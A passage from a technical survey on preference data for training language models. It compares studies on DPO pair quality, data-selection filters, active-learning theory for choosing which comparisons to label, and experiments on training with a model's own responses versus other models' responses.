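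Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that the rejected responses were so good that DPO trained Tülu away from things it should have been learning.

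### Whether the two findings conflict

Much of the conflict arises because the two studies asked different questions. Pan and colleagues asked whether better preferred responses lead to a better model, whereas Geng and colleagues asked whether preferred responses have to be better than the model's own. The worked example is consistent with both studies, since training on weak data made the good response more common, and improving the preferred responses made it more common still. Pan and colleagues' results also give some support to Geng and colleagues' claim, because training on pairs that preferred low-tier to worst-tier responses raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%.

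Studies disagree about how far improving the preferred responses keeps helping. Geng and colleagues found little further gain once these responses were about as good as the model's own. Pan and colleagues, starting from the same model, found gains all the way to the top quality tier. One possible reason is that Pan and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks. Another is that Pan and colleagues' lower tiers may have been worse than the model's own responses, a range in which both studies found that quality matters. The two papers graded responses on different scales, so their results cannot confirm this.

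Some developers require both a high-quality preferred response and a gap in quality between it and the rejected one. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of these Japanese models kept a helpfulness pair only if a judge model scored the preferred response above 6 and the rejected one at least 2 points lower. They also discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

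People who label responses can follow the same logic. Generating more candidates for each prompt costs little and makes a good one more likely. Searching for an especially bad response to reject is probably not worth the effort.

### When model size is a poor label

Later studies found that labels based on model size are less dependable than the first results suggested. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took a preference dataset with responses from many models and labels from a judge, and regenerated its responses with one pair of models at a time. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models also did worse with pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B than with the original data.

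The problem, they argue, is that two fixed models differ in habits as well as quality. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p_c of the larger model's responses and a share p_r of the smaller one's. Someone who looked only at that feature could guess the label with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%. Guessing that the response with bullet points came from the larger model, and choosing at random when both or neither have them, is right 75% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss by teaching the model to use bullet points, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the preferred response was longer in 55% of pairs in the original dataset. For one pair of models, a simple classifier could perfectly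 separate their maths answers by formatting.

This evidence is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and train again. They found that drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four models they trained. Gemma2-2B gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. But the judge-labelled data still produced much better results. They did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best for Geng and colleagues, so the method's success may depend heavily on which two models a team picks.

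Model size is also a less reliable guide on some tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared labels based on model size with known answers. Both responses were wrong in most pairs, so the known answers could rank only 18% to 24% of pairs. Among those, the labels were right 84% to 89% of the time on search tasks but about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Training on pairs from one family of search models did not improve a stronger model.

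A preferred response may not need a correct final answer to be useful for training a model to reason. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built four datasets from 3,500 maths problems, one for each combination of right and wrong answers in the preferred and rejected responses, and trained Nemotron-8B on each. All four datasets, including the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones, raised the model's maths score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Lee and colleagues infer that the model learns from the quality of the reasoning, but it could also be that any DPO training on maths solutions helps this model a little.

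### Filters that keep part of a preference dataset

If some preference pairs improve a model more than others, a team could train on only the useful ones. Four research groups tried this with different selection rules, some of them opposite.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, keep pairs with a large margin, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. They calculate one margin with an existing reward model and another with a small model trained by DPO on 2,000 of the pairs, using how much that training changed the probability of each response. They convert each margin into a probability P that the label is right and combine the two:

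P = P₁P₂ / ( P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) )

If both probabilities are 0.9, the combined value is 0.99. If one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, the combined value is 0.5, so the pair ranks well below pairs that the two scorers agree on.

Selective DPO removes the pairs that are too difficult for a model. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split the dataset into random halves three times and train a model on each half. They compute the DPO loss of each pair using the models that were not trained on it, and leave out the half of the dataset with the highest average loss. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, so these pairs were not simply mislabelled. The best share of the dataset to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion, so larger models could use more of the difficult pairs.

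Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, do the reverse and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, measured by a model already trained on preferences. They reason correctly that these pairs produce larger updates during training, but pairs with the wrong label also produce large updates.

The fourth method ranks prompts instead of pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, have the model write five responses to each prompt, and a reward model r scores them. For every two responses, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference in score into a probability of preference, and the prompt's preference variance is the variance of those probabilities:

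PVar(x) = Var[ σ( r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ) ) ]

If all five responses have the same score, every probability is 50% and the variance is zero. For two responses whose scores differ by 3, the probabilities are 95% and 5%, depending on the order, and the variance is about 0.20, out of a maximum of 0.25. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because its answers are all alike, so labeling them would teach the model little.

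The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. The studies used different models and settings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Pairs or prompts kept | Model trained | Share kept | Random subset of equal size | Full dataset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margins (Deng and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B after SFT | 10% | 12.3% | 17.3% | 19.5% |
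| Largest margins (Deng and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10% | 22.7% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| Easiest half (Gao and colleagues) | Mistral-7B-SFT | 50% | – | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Easiest half (Gao and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 50% | – | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Smallest margins (Qi and colleagues) | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 10% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Highest variance (Guo and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | – | 32.5% | 34.3% |
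| Highest variance, new labels from a reward model (Guo and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50% | 34.9% | – | 36.2% |

### How far to trust the gains

The large-margin filter has the best-supported gain, about 7 points over a random subset of the same size. On a summarization dataset, 2,000 pairs chosen by the filter gave a win rate of 83%, compared with 47% for 2,000 random pairs and 37% for the full dataset. On a dialogue dataset, the filtered pairs gave 90%, slightly below the 92% for the full data. But the filter uses a reward model trained on separate preference data, so these results also depend on preference information from outside the selected tenth.

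Selective DPO has the largest gains in the table, but Gao and colleagues took the full-dataset figures from another paper, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gains. In their own comparison across four models, which used a reward model as the judge, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 points. Models trained with their method also tend to write longer responses, and Mistral-7B gained 16.4 points in uncorrected win rate but 12.0 when length was controlled for.

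In Qi and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, the small-margin filter beat random selection by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. Training on a random 10% of UltraFeedback came within a point of training on all of it, so matching the full dataset with 10% of the pairs is less remarkable than it sounds. They also report that the filter beat Selective DPO, but they limited Selective DPO to the easiest 10% of pairs, while its developers recommend keeping half.

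These results are hard to reconcile with those of Deng and colleagues. Qi and colleagues rank margins from the most negative upwards, so their smallest tenth probably includes many pairs whose label the scoring model would reverse. When Deng and colleagues trained on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative margins of this kind, the win rate on an older version of AlpacaEval was 37%, against 83% for random pairs. The two studies used different scoring models, and a pair that is difficult under one model may be a labelling error under another. Nobody has yet tested both rules with the same scoring model, so a team has no good reason to favour pairs with small or negative margins.

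Selecting prompts by preference variance gave a smaller advantage. Guo and colleagues compared the top half of prompts with a random half for two models and two datasets, and the top half led by 0.2 to 3.4 points. They did not compare the top 10% with a random 10%. They describe the UltraFeedback labels in that experiment as human, but the labels came from automatic scoring, as Qi and colleagues explain.

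### Which methods save labels

The methods of Deng, Gao and Qi and their colleagues can all score a pair only after someone has labelled which response is better, so, like most filters for demonstrations, they discard data that has already been paid for. Labelling the roughly 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback at $1.30 each would cost $78,000, even if the team kept only a few. These methods are more useful for improving a model trained on a public dataset, or for removing bad labels from a team's own data.

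Preference variance can reduce the number of labels a team needs, because it can be computed from just prompts, the model's own responses and a reward model. A team with 60,000 logged prompts could score them all and pay $7,800 for comparisons on 6,000. The reward model can be small, since selection still worked when Guo and colleagues used one with a billion parameters. But its scores have to reflect the differences that matter to the team, and a general reward model may give the same score to two medical answers that a doctor would rank very differently.

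Lee and colleagues combined size-based labels with selection. From 16,500 pairs of maths solutions, they kept the 5,000 that a judge model rated as having the largest gaps in reasoning quality. Accuracy on hard problems stayed within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set. The selection reduced the amount of training rather than annotation, since none of the pairs had human labels.

Delta learning needs no preference annotation, but it can teach only one preference, for responses that resemble a larger model's. That may be enough to improve general skills such as maths or following instructions. Model size does not indicate how cautious a clinic wants its answers to be or which tone suits a charity's donors, so a few thousand human labels are better used for those comparisons.

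## Theory of which comparisons to label

Preference variance is a way to select prompts before anyone has labelled them, and theorists have studied which rule for such choices is best. They assume a pool of prompts, each with two or more candidate responses, and a budget of n labels. They also assume that every response has a hidden reward and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A selection rule determines which pairs the annotators see, often based on the labels collected so far.

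Most of the theory also assumes that the reward is linear. A language model turns a prompt x and response y into a list of d numbers called features, φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(x, y). The features are known, so learning what people prefer means estimating the weights θ. The features usually come from the model's last layer. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun lists 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B.

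### Dueling bandits

In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between finding the best machine and using it. In a dueling bandit problem, the gambler tries two machines at a time and learns only which did better. Ji, He and Gu (2024) described alignment as a contextual dueling bandit problem, with candidate responses as the machines and the annotator's choice as the result. It is contextual because the best response depends on the prompt. The number of labels their method needs grows with d²/Δ², where Δ is the gap in reward between the best response and worse ones, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels.

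The gambler usually wants to find the Condorcet winner while keeping regret low. *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) defines the Condorcet winner as the option that beats every other in a direct comparison. Regret adds up how much worse the compared options were than the best one. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) distinguishes strong regret, which is zero only when both options are the best one, from weak regret, which is zero when either is.

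Low regret is a sensible goal for a search engine testing results on its users, since each poor result makes the search worse for someone. It suits a labelling project less well, because paying an annotator to read a poor response costs no more than paying for a good one. The only pair with no strong regret is also the best response compared with itself, which provides no information. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) therefore compares dueling bandit methods with two rules designed for building datasets, DRTS and DeltaUCB. Both rules pair a response that could be very good with one that could be very bad.

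### The information in one label

Let z be the difference between the features of two responses, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). The chance that an annotator prefers y₁ is then p = σ(θ·z). If s is 1 when the annotator chooses y₁ and 0 otherwise, the log-probability of the label is

ℓ(θ) = s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)

The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p)z, so the first derivative of ℓ is (s − p)z and the second is −p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Reversing the sign gives the Fisher information:

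I = p(1 − p) · zzᵀ

A larger value means the label narrows down θ more. The factor p(1 − p) depends on how evenly people split, and the matrix zzᵀ shows which features the label is about. The formula does not contain the label s, so a team with an estimate of p can calculate the information before paying for the label.

The table multiplies p(1 − p) by the squared length of z.

| Pair | Share preferring the better response | Length of z | Information |
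|---|---|---|---|
| Even, with different responses | 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fairly clear | 73% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Very clear | 95% | 1 | 0.0475 |
| Even, with near-duplicates | 50% | 0.1 | 0.0025 |

One label on the even pair gives as much information as about five on the very clear pair. It would take 100 labels on the near-duplicates to give that much, although they are just as evenly matched as the even pair. Evenly matched responses are worth labelling only when their different strengths cancel out, for example when one is more accurate and the other easier to read, and not when they are practically the same.

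Labeling the most evenly matched pairs is therefore not always best. If rewards depended on a single feature, two responses would be evenly matched only if they had the same amount of it, which would make z zero. The most informative pair would be one where people prefer one response about 92% of the time.

A predicted 50% can also mean either that people are split or that the reward function is still uncertain. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, describes a score that separates these cases. It takes the total uncertainty about the label and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the reward function were known. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible, and one predicts that 95% of people will prefer response A while the other predicts 5%. The label provides 0.71 bits of information about which function is correct. If both predict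 50%, it provides none, because either answer leaves them equally plausible.

### D-optimal design

The information from separate labels adds up to a matrix M, the sum of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the chosen pairs. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around the best estimate, and its volume shrinks as the determinant of M grows. A D-optimal design chooses the pairs that make this determinant as large as possible. Choosing one pair at a time, the gain from the next is

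log( 1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀM⁻¹z )

The term zᵀM⁻¹z measures the remaining uncertainty in the reward difference between the two responses. Labelling a pair lowers this term for every similar pair, so the rule avoids redundancy without a separate diversity score.

Suppose there are two features, accuracy and brevity, and M starts as the identity matrix, with a determinant of 1. Each available pair is evenly matched and differs in only one feature, by 2, so a label adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the entry for that feature. Ten labels on accuracy raise the determinant to 11 × 1 = 11, which shrinks the plausible region to 30% of its original area. Five labels on each feature raise the determinant to 6 × 6 = 36, which shrinks the region to 17% of its original area.

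Calculating p requires the weights being learned from the labels, so most methods use the current estimate of the weights and update it as labels arrive. Some methods leave out p(1 − p) to save computation. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Liu, Shi and Sun point out that these methods may not be optimal, since they treat a 95–5 pair the same as a 50–50 pair with the same z.

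### Guarantees for DPO

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a D-optimal design for DPO. They assumed that the logarithm of a response's probability is linear in the last-layer features, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The information in a label then has the same form as before, multiplied by β². Their method, ADPO, repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

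1. Fit the model to the labels collected so far.
2. Estimate p for each unlabelled pair.
3. Calculate how much each pair would increase the determinant.
4. Buy a label for the pair with the largest increase.

They proved that, with high probability, the largest error in the model's log-odds over all pairs in the pool is at most of order d/√n. Quadrupling the number of labels, n, halves this bound. The error in any predicted preference probability is at most a quarter of the error in the log-odds.

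The limit is too loose to help a small team. With β at 1, the paper's other assumptions already keep the error at or below 2. With 4,096 features, d/√n falls below 2 only after about 4 million labels, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Kveton and colleagues note that a different proof would replace d with roughly √d, but that would still require thousands or tens of thousands of labels. The theorem also does not compare ADPO with random selection. Kveton and colleagues acknowledge that random selection is often competitive, because the pairs in a real pool may already cover the feature space fairly evenly.

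A language model's reward may not be linear in fixed features, and fine-tuning changes the features. *ActiveDPO* (2025) addresses this by measuring uncertainty with the gradients of the model being trained, compressed to about 8,192 numbers. The supporting theory covers a simple, fully connected network, and *ActiveDPO* argues that the theory's conclusions extend to transformers.

### Ranking every pair correctly

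*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that standard designs optimize the wrong quantity. D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about the weights, and the related G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any pair. Neither accounts for whether the order of the two responses is already clear. For example, an interval of 1 to 5 for the reward difference settles a pair's order, while a narrower interval of −0.5 to 1 leaves the order uncertain, so that pair needs more labels.

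The simpler rule picks the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, defined as half the interval's width minus the distance of its midpoint from zero. The wide interval scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the narrow one scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the rule picks the pair with the narrow interval.

Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval. Suppose there are d pairs that each depend on a different feature, and the reward difference is 1 for all but one of them and a small ε for the last. To get every order right, the widest-interval rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels, whereas Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

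They also designed a more elaborate algorithm and compared the main term in the number of labels it needs with a lower bound that applies to any method. If no pair is more lopsided than 95–5, the two differ by a factor of at most about 2.6, again ignoring constants and logarithms. But the algorithm labels some pairs repeatedly, and for technical reasons it discards the labels from its main rounds and collects new ones for the final estimate.

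Ranking every pair correctly also takes many labels. When two responses differ in reward by 0.1, people prefer the better one 52.5% of the time, so a team would need about 1,100 labels on that pair for the majority to be right with 95% probability. A team with a budget of a few thousand labels has little reason to use so many on two responses that people like almost equally.

### The worst case for random selection

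*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing prompts at random can leave a gap in reward that does not close within the budget. Its example has N prompts, each with two responses described by two features. Let z be the first response's features minus the second's. For every prompt but one, z is (1, 0), and for the remaining prompt it is (−½, √3/2). The true weights are α(½, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt.

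With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, a random sample misses the odd prompt 95% of the time. In the example, α is so high that people prefer the first response 99.99% of the time, so there is about a 90% chance that the sample misses the odd prompt and all 500 labels agree. In that case, the best-fitting weights are (α, 0), which give the right answer for 9,999 prompts and a confident wrong answer for the odd one.

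An active rule would reach the odd prompt by its second label, because that prompt's z points in a direction that the other prompts leave unexplored. Das and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap left by their rule, APO. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, but it is multiplied by √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). A 95–5 pair gives a value of about 21, but κ is at least 10,000 in the example above. The bound is therefore far too loose to show that APO would succeed there with 500 labels, although it clearly would, given the geometry.

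The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Das and colleagues measure the loss at the worst prompt, which is 9.2 in this example. The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001. The worst prompt matters if it is a suicidal message to a clinic's chatbot, but much less if it is an unusual request for a recipe. The example also requires the odd type of prompt to be extremely rare. If 1% of the prompts were of that type, a random sample of 500 would contain about five.

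### Coverage and on-policy responses

Selection rules can only choose among the responses in the pool. If a good model would often do something that the sampled responses almost never do, labels will reveal little about whether people like it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define coverage through V(π), the covariance of the features in a model's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage of a target model π* by a sampling model π is the smallest number C for which

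V(π*) ⪯ C · V(π)

The symbol ⪯ means the inequality holds in every direction of the feature space. A high C means poor coverage, because the target varies in some direction in which the sampling model hardly varies.

Suppose the only relevant feature is whether a response cites a source, and the target model cites one in half of its responses. If a share q of responses have a feature, its variance is q(1 − q), and two random responses differ in it with probability 2q(1 − q).

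| Sampling model | Share citing a source | C | Pairs in 1,000 that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 1% | 25 | 20 |
| After one round of training | 20% | 1.6 | 320 |
| Target model | 50% | 1 | 500 |

Only pairs that differ in a feature carry information about whether people prefer it. Twenty labels may be enough to show that people like citations and to make the model use them more often. The next thousand on-policy pairs then contain 16 times as many useful comparisons as a thousand pairs from the initial model. An off-policy dataset drawn from the initial model still yields only 20 useful comparisons per thousand, however many labels the team buys.

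Kim and colleagues proved that on-policy DPO improves in this way if each batch is large enough, with the error falling by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Let C be the worst coverage within the initial distance R of the target, and let ε be the error allowed at the end. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the number of features, a method restricted to the initial model's responses needs C/ε² labels in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about ln(R/ε) rounds with batches of C or R²/ε² labels, whichever is larger. When C is 1,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 labels for the restricted method and 10,000 for on-policy DPO, in four batches of 2,500.

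The comparison explains why fresh responses help, but it can't be used to plan a budget because the batch size required in the proof includes a constant of about 2,800 and a factor that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of features. The lower limit for fixed data assumes that the responses come from the initial model. If they come from a different model, the limit depends on that model's coverage instead, so an off-policy dataset from a model closer to the target could be better than the initial model's output.

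Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the middle batches can be smaller than the others. Kim and colleagues suggest using more labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when the aim is precision.

### A design with two rounds

Four rounds of labelling mean three pauses for retraining, during which annotators have nothing to do. Kim and colleagues also propose a method that needs only two rounds:

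1. For each prompt, calculate the mix of responses that minimizes the largest remaining uncertainty about any response (a G-optimal design), then choose how often to use each prompt in a similar way.
2. Draw half of the first batch from this design and half from the initial model. Label the pairs and train with DPO.
3. Draw the second batch half from the same design and half from the updated model, then label and train again.

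The designed half covers directions poorly represented in the initial model's responses. This gives the first update good coverage, so the number of labels no longer depends on C. The number needed per round grows with dR²/ε². With d = 10 features, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, each round takes about 25,000 labels before constants. The theorem applies only when ε is at most of order 1/d. The method also requires a list of all possible responses to every prompt, which nobody can make for free text. A team could approximate the method by adding deliberately varied responses to the model's own, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

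### Exploration can compare the wrong responses

Some methods steer the model towards responses that might be good but are still uncertain, instead of adding a designed sample. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) showed that this can fail even with three possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. If the early labels don't involve the good response, an existing method called VPO can keep favouring the two poor ones, because their rewards relative to the good one remain uncertain. It then compares the poor responses with each other, which doesn't resolve that uncertainty. With a maximum reward of 1 and β at 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the model stays far from the best possible model for about 11,000 labels.

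Comparing every new response with one from a fixed reference model causes a different problem. If the reference model is poor, the new response nearly always wins, so the label carries little information. Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current model and one from the previous version. They prove that regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, without the exponential waiting times. But the proof covers only a single prompt with a short list of responses, and regret is again the measure of success.

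### Annotators who disagree

All these results assume that labels come from one stable set of preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which each annotator has a reliability b, so that the chance of preferring y₁ is σ(b θ·z). The information in a label becomes b²p(1 − p)zzᵀ. On a pair where p = 1/2, an annotator with b = 2 provides four times as much information as one with b = 1, and is worth hiring at up to four times the price. *Dual Active Learning* uses a D-optimal design to choose the annotator along with the pair. But an annotator's reliability may vary by subject, and estimating it uses some of the labels.

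Disagreement about values is harder to handle. If 60% of annotators want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, p(1 − p) is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. A selection rule would rate such pairs as highly informative, but more labels would only refine an average that suits neither group. Preferences can also be circular, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce that pattern, and there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that usually beats each of the others. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that the MSLR-WEB10k dataset has no Condorcet winner and offers the Borda winner, the option with the best average result against the others, as an alternative.

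### Information and training value

The theory favours close contests between different responses, whereas the controlled DPO experiments mostly favoured pairs with a clear quality gap. The two can differ because the theory measures how precisely labels determine a reward function, while the experiments measured how good a model became after training. When two responses are equally likely to win, the label is random, and DPO raises the probability of whichever response won. Over many pairs, these random effects cancel out and the model can learn the underlying weights, but they cancel out less completely in a small dataset used for one or two passes. The information formula also depends only on the difference between two responses, so it gives the same value to a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones with the same z and p. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred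 response had the largest effect on the trained model.

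## Experiments on labelling the model's own responses

If coverage theory is right, a model learns most from labels that compare responses it would write itself. Researchers have tested this by training copies of one model on its own responses and on those of other models. A model supplied the labels in nearly all of these experiments, because each new batch of responses needs new labels and few teams can keep annotators available between batches.

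### The on-policy loop

On-policy preference training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current model write two responses to each.
2. Ask annotators which response in each pair is better.
3. Train the model on the new pairs, for example with DPO.
4. Return to the first step with the updated model.

The cheaper alternative is to train once on a public dataset such as UltraFeedback, which requires no new labels or pauses, but the responses are off-policy. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that SFT on these responses brings the model closer to them, but preference training then moves it away again.

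Kim and colleagues run DPO for several rounds and keep the original model as the reference throughout. If each updated model became the next reference, the rewards would compound, because one round multiplies a response's probability by e^(r/β) and five rounds multiply it by e^(5r/β). Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their values of r/β differ by 1. The better one should end up with a 73% share, but five rounds with a moving reference give it 99.3%. REBEL, a related method that does move its reference, reached a length-controlled win rate of 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. The drop is consistent with compounding rewards, but it is small enough that it could be noise.

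### Early comparisons of online and offline training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of its own fresh responses, with a larger version choosing the better response in each pair throughout training. Human raters preferred this online model to an offline one, trained with DPO on existing human-labelled pairs, in 64% of summarization comparisons, and preferred the offline model in 8%. For helpfulness the figures were 59% and 20%. The models differed both in who labelled the data and in who wrote the responses, so the experiment cannot separate these effects. The online model also used far more labels. It overtook the offline model after about 4,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or 512,000 labels, which would cost about $666,000 at $1.30 each.

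Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training starting from the same labels. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled four existing datasets in place of people. Offline training used these labels directly, while online training used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labelled fresh responses from the model being trained. Both used the same loss, which is similar to DPO's. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, so fresh responses improved the model without more simulated human labels.

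To find out why, the researchers saved every labelled pair from the online run and trained another model on them in random order. On three of the four datasets, this was little better than ordinary offline training. The order mattered because it matched each pair to the stage at which the model would have written it. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling made the results much worse. Training on pairs written by the finished online model also barely helped, even though they were much better than the starting model's. All these experiments used models with 770 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

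In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) used small artificial tasks and full-size language models to study which problems call for fresh responses. Sampling fresh responses helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the starting model. When the starting model already produced good responses often, training on fixed data could work just as well.

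### When other models' responses are as good or better

Later experiments with larger models found a much less consistent advantage. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared DPO on the model's own responses with DPO on responses from other sources, changing only the source and labelling both sets with a reward model. They sampled the model's own responses once, before training, so they tested a single round of the loop. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the model's own responses gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on maths prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations.

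Li and Khashabi conclude that on-policy data helps mainly on tasks with right or wrong answers. The evidence is thin, because the four categories are parts of AlpacaEval 2, which has only 805 prompts, and because a judge model compared the maths answers instead of checking whether they were correct. Judge models can prefer wrong maths answers by a wide margin, as they did in the experiment with LIMA's examples.

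The evidence for mixing the two sources is stronger. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on equal numbers of pairs.

| Starting model | Dataset | Other models' responses | Own responses | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
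| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The mixture did best every time, while the two pure sources were within a point of each other. The paper's summary gives an average gain of 6.03 points, but that figure matches only the Tülu rows. Over all four rows, the mixture beat the average of the two pure sources by 4.5 points. It also beat the better pure source by 0.35 to 1.12 points on an average of eight benchmarks.

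Variety alone does not explain the gain. When Li and Khashabi made the model's own responses more varied, by sampling more randomly or asking for different answers, both the responses and the trained model got worse. The mixture improved further when they kept only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest reward scores and added an equal number of the model's own pairs. A small team could do the same with a public dataset and pay only to label its own model's responses.

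How much training the model has already had also matters. In *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Mistral-7B model that had gone through SFT but little other post-training improved more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own. Two models that were already instruction-tuned improved more from their own pairs. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

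| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9% / 35.1% | 65.8% / 54.6% |
| Own responses | 48.1% / 35.2% | 68.4% / 56.8% |
| Qwen's first few tokens, continued by the model | 50.6% / 37.9% | 71.9% / 60.8% |

The reversal is barely visible for Llama. The choice of outside model can matter more, since Gemma scored only 57.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with pairs from Athene-70B, another strong model.

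A lightly trained model writes weak responses, so it may learn more from a better preferred response than from a familiar one. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' findings on the quality of preferred responses. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh sampling helps most when good responses are rare, which may seem to conflict with this. But Wang and colleagues sampled only from the starting model, whereas repeated rounds of sampling can move a model gradually towards better responses.

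The last row of the table shows the researchers' compromise, in which Qwen writes the first two to eight tokens of a response and the model in training finishes it. For Gemma, these responses scored almost as high with a reward model as Qwen's own and were nearly as typical of Gemma as the ones Gemma wrote alone. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because the researchers searched for good training settings for this method but used published settings for the model's own responses.

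One of their results appears to contradict *SIMPLEMIX*. Adding one Qwen response to four of Llama's own gave a win rate of only 36.1%. Those runs used WPO, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to typical responses. WPO also did badly with the continued responses, at 37.4%, so the low win rate is more likely due to the training method than to the mixing.

### Several rounds or several passes

Experiments that sample only once cannot show what later rounds add. Kim and colleagues tested this on a summarization task, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model and labels from a reward model. They compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model improved substantially. The model trained on the fixed pairs levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

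They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8% after one on-policy round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. Three passes over fixed data gave 41.3%, better than one on-policy round but worse than two.

Neither experiment holds the number of labels constant, because the on-policy models received new labels in every round. In the summarization task, five rounds used five times as many labels as five passes over the fixed data. The extra labels cost little when a reward model provides them, but a team paying people would want to know how the fixed-data model would have done with five times as many pairs.

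### Forgetting
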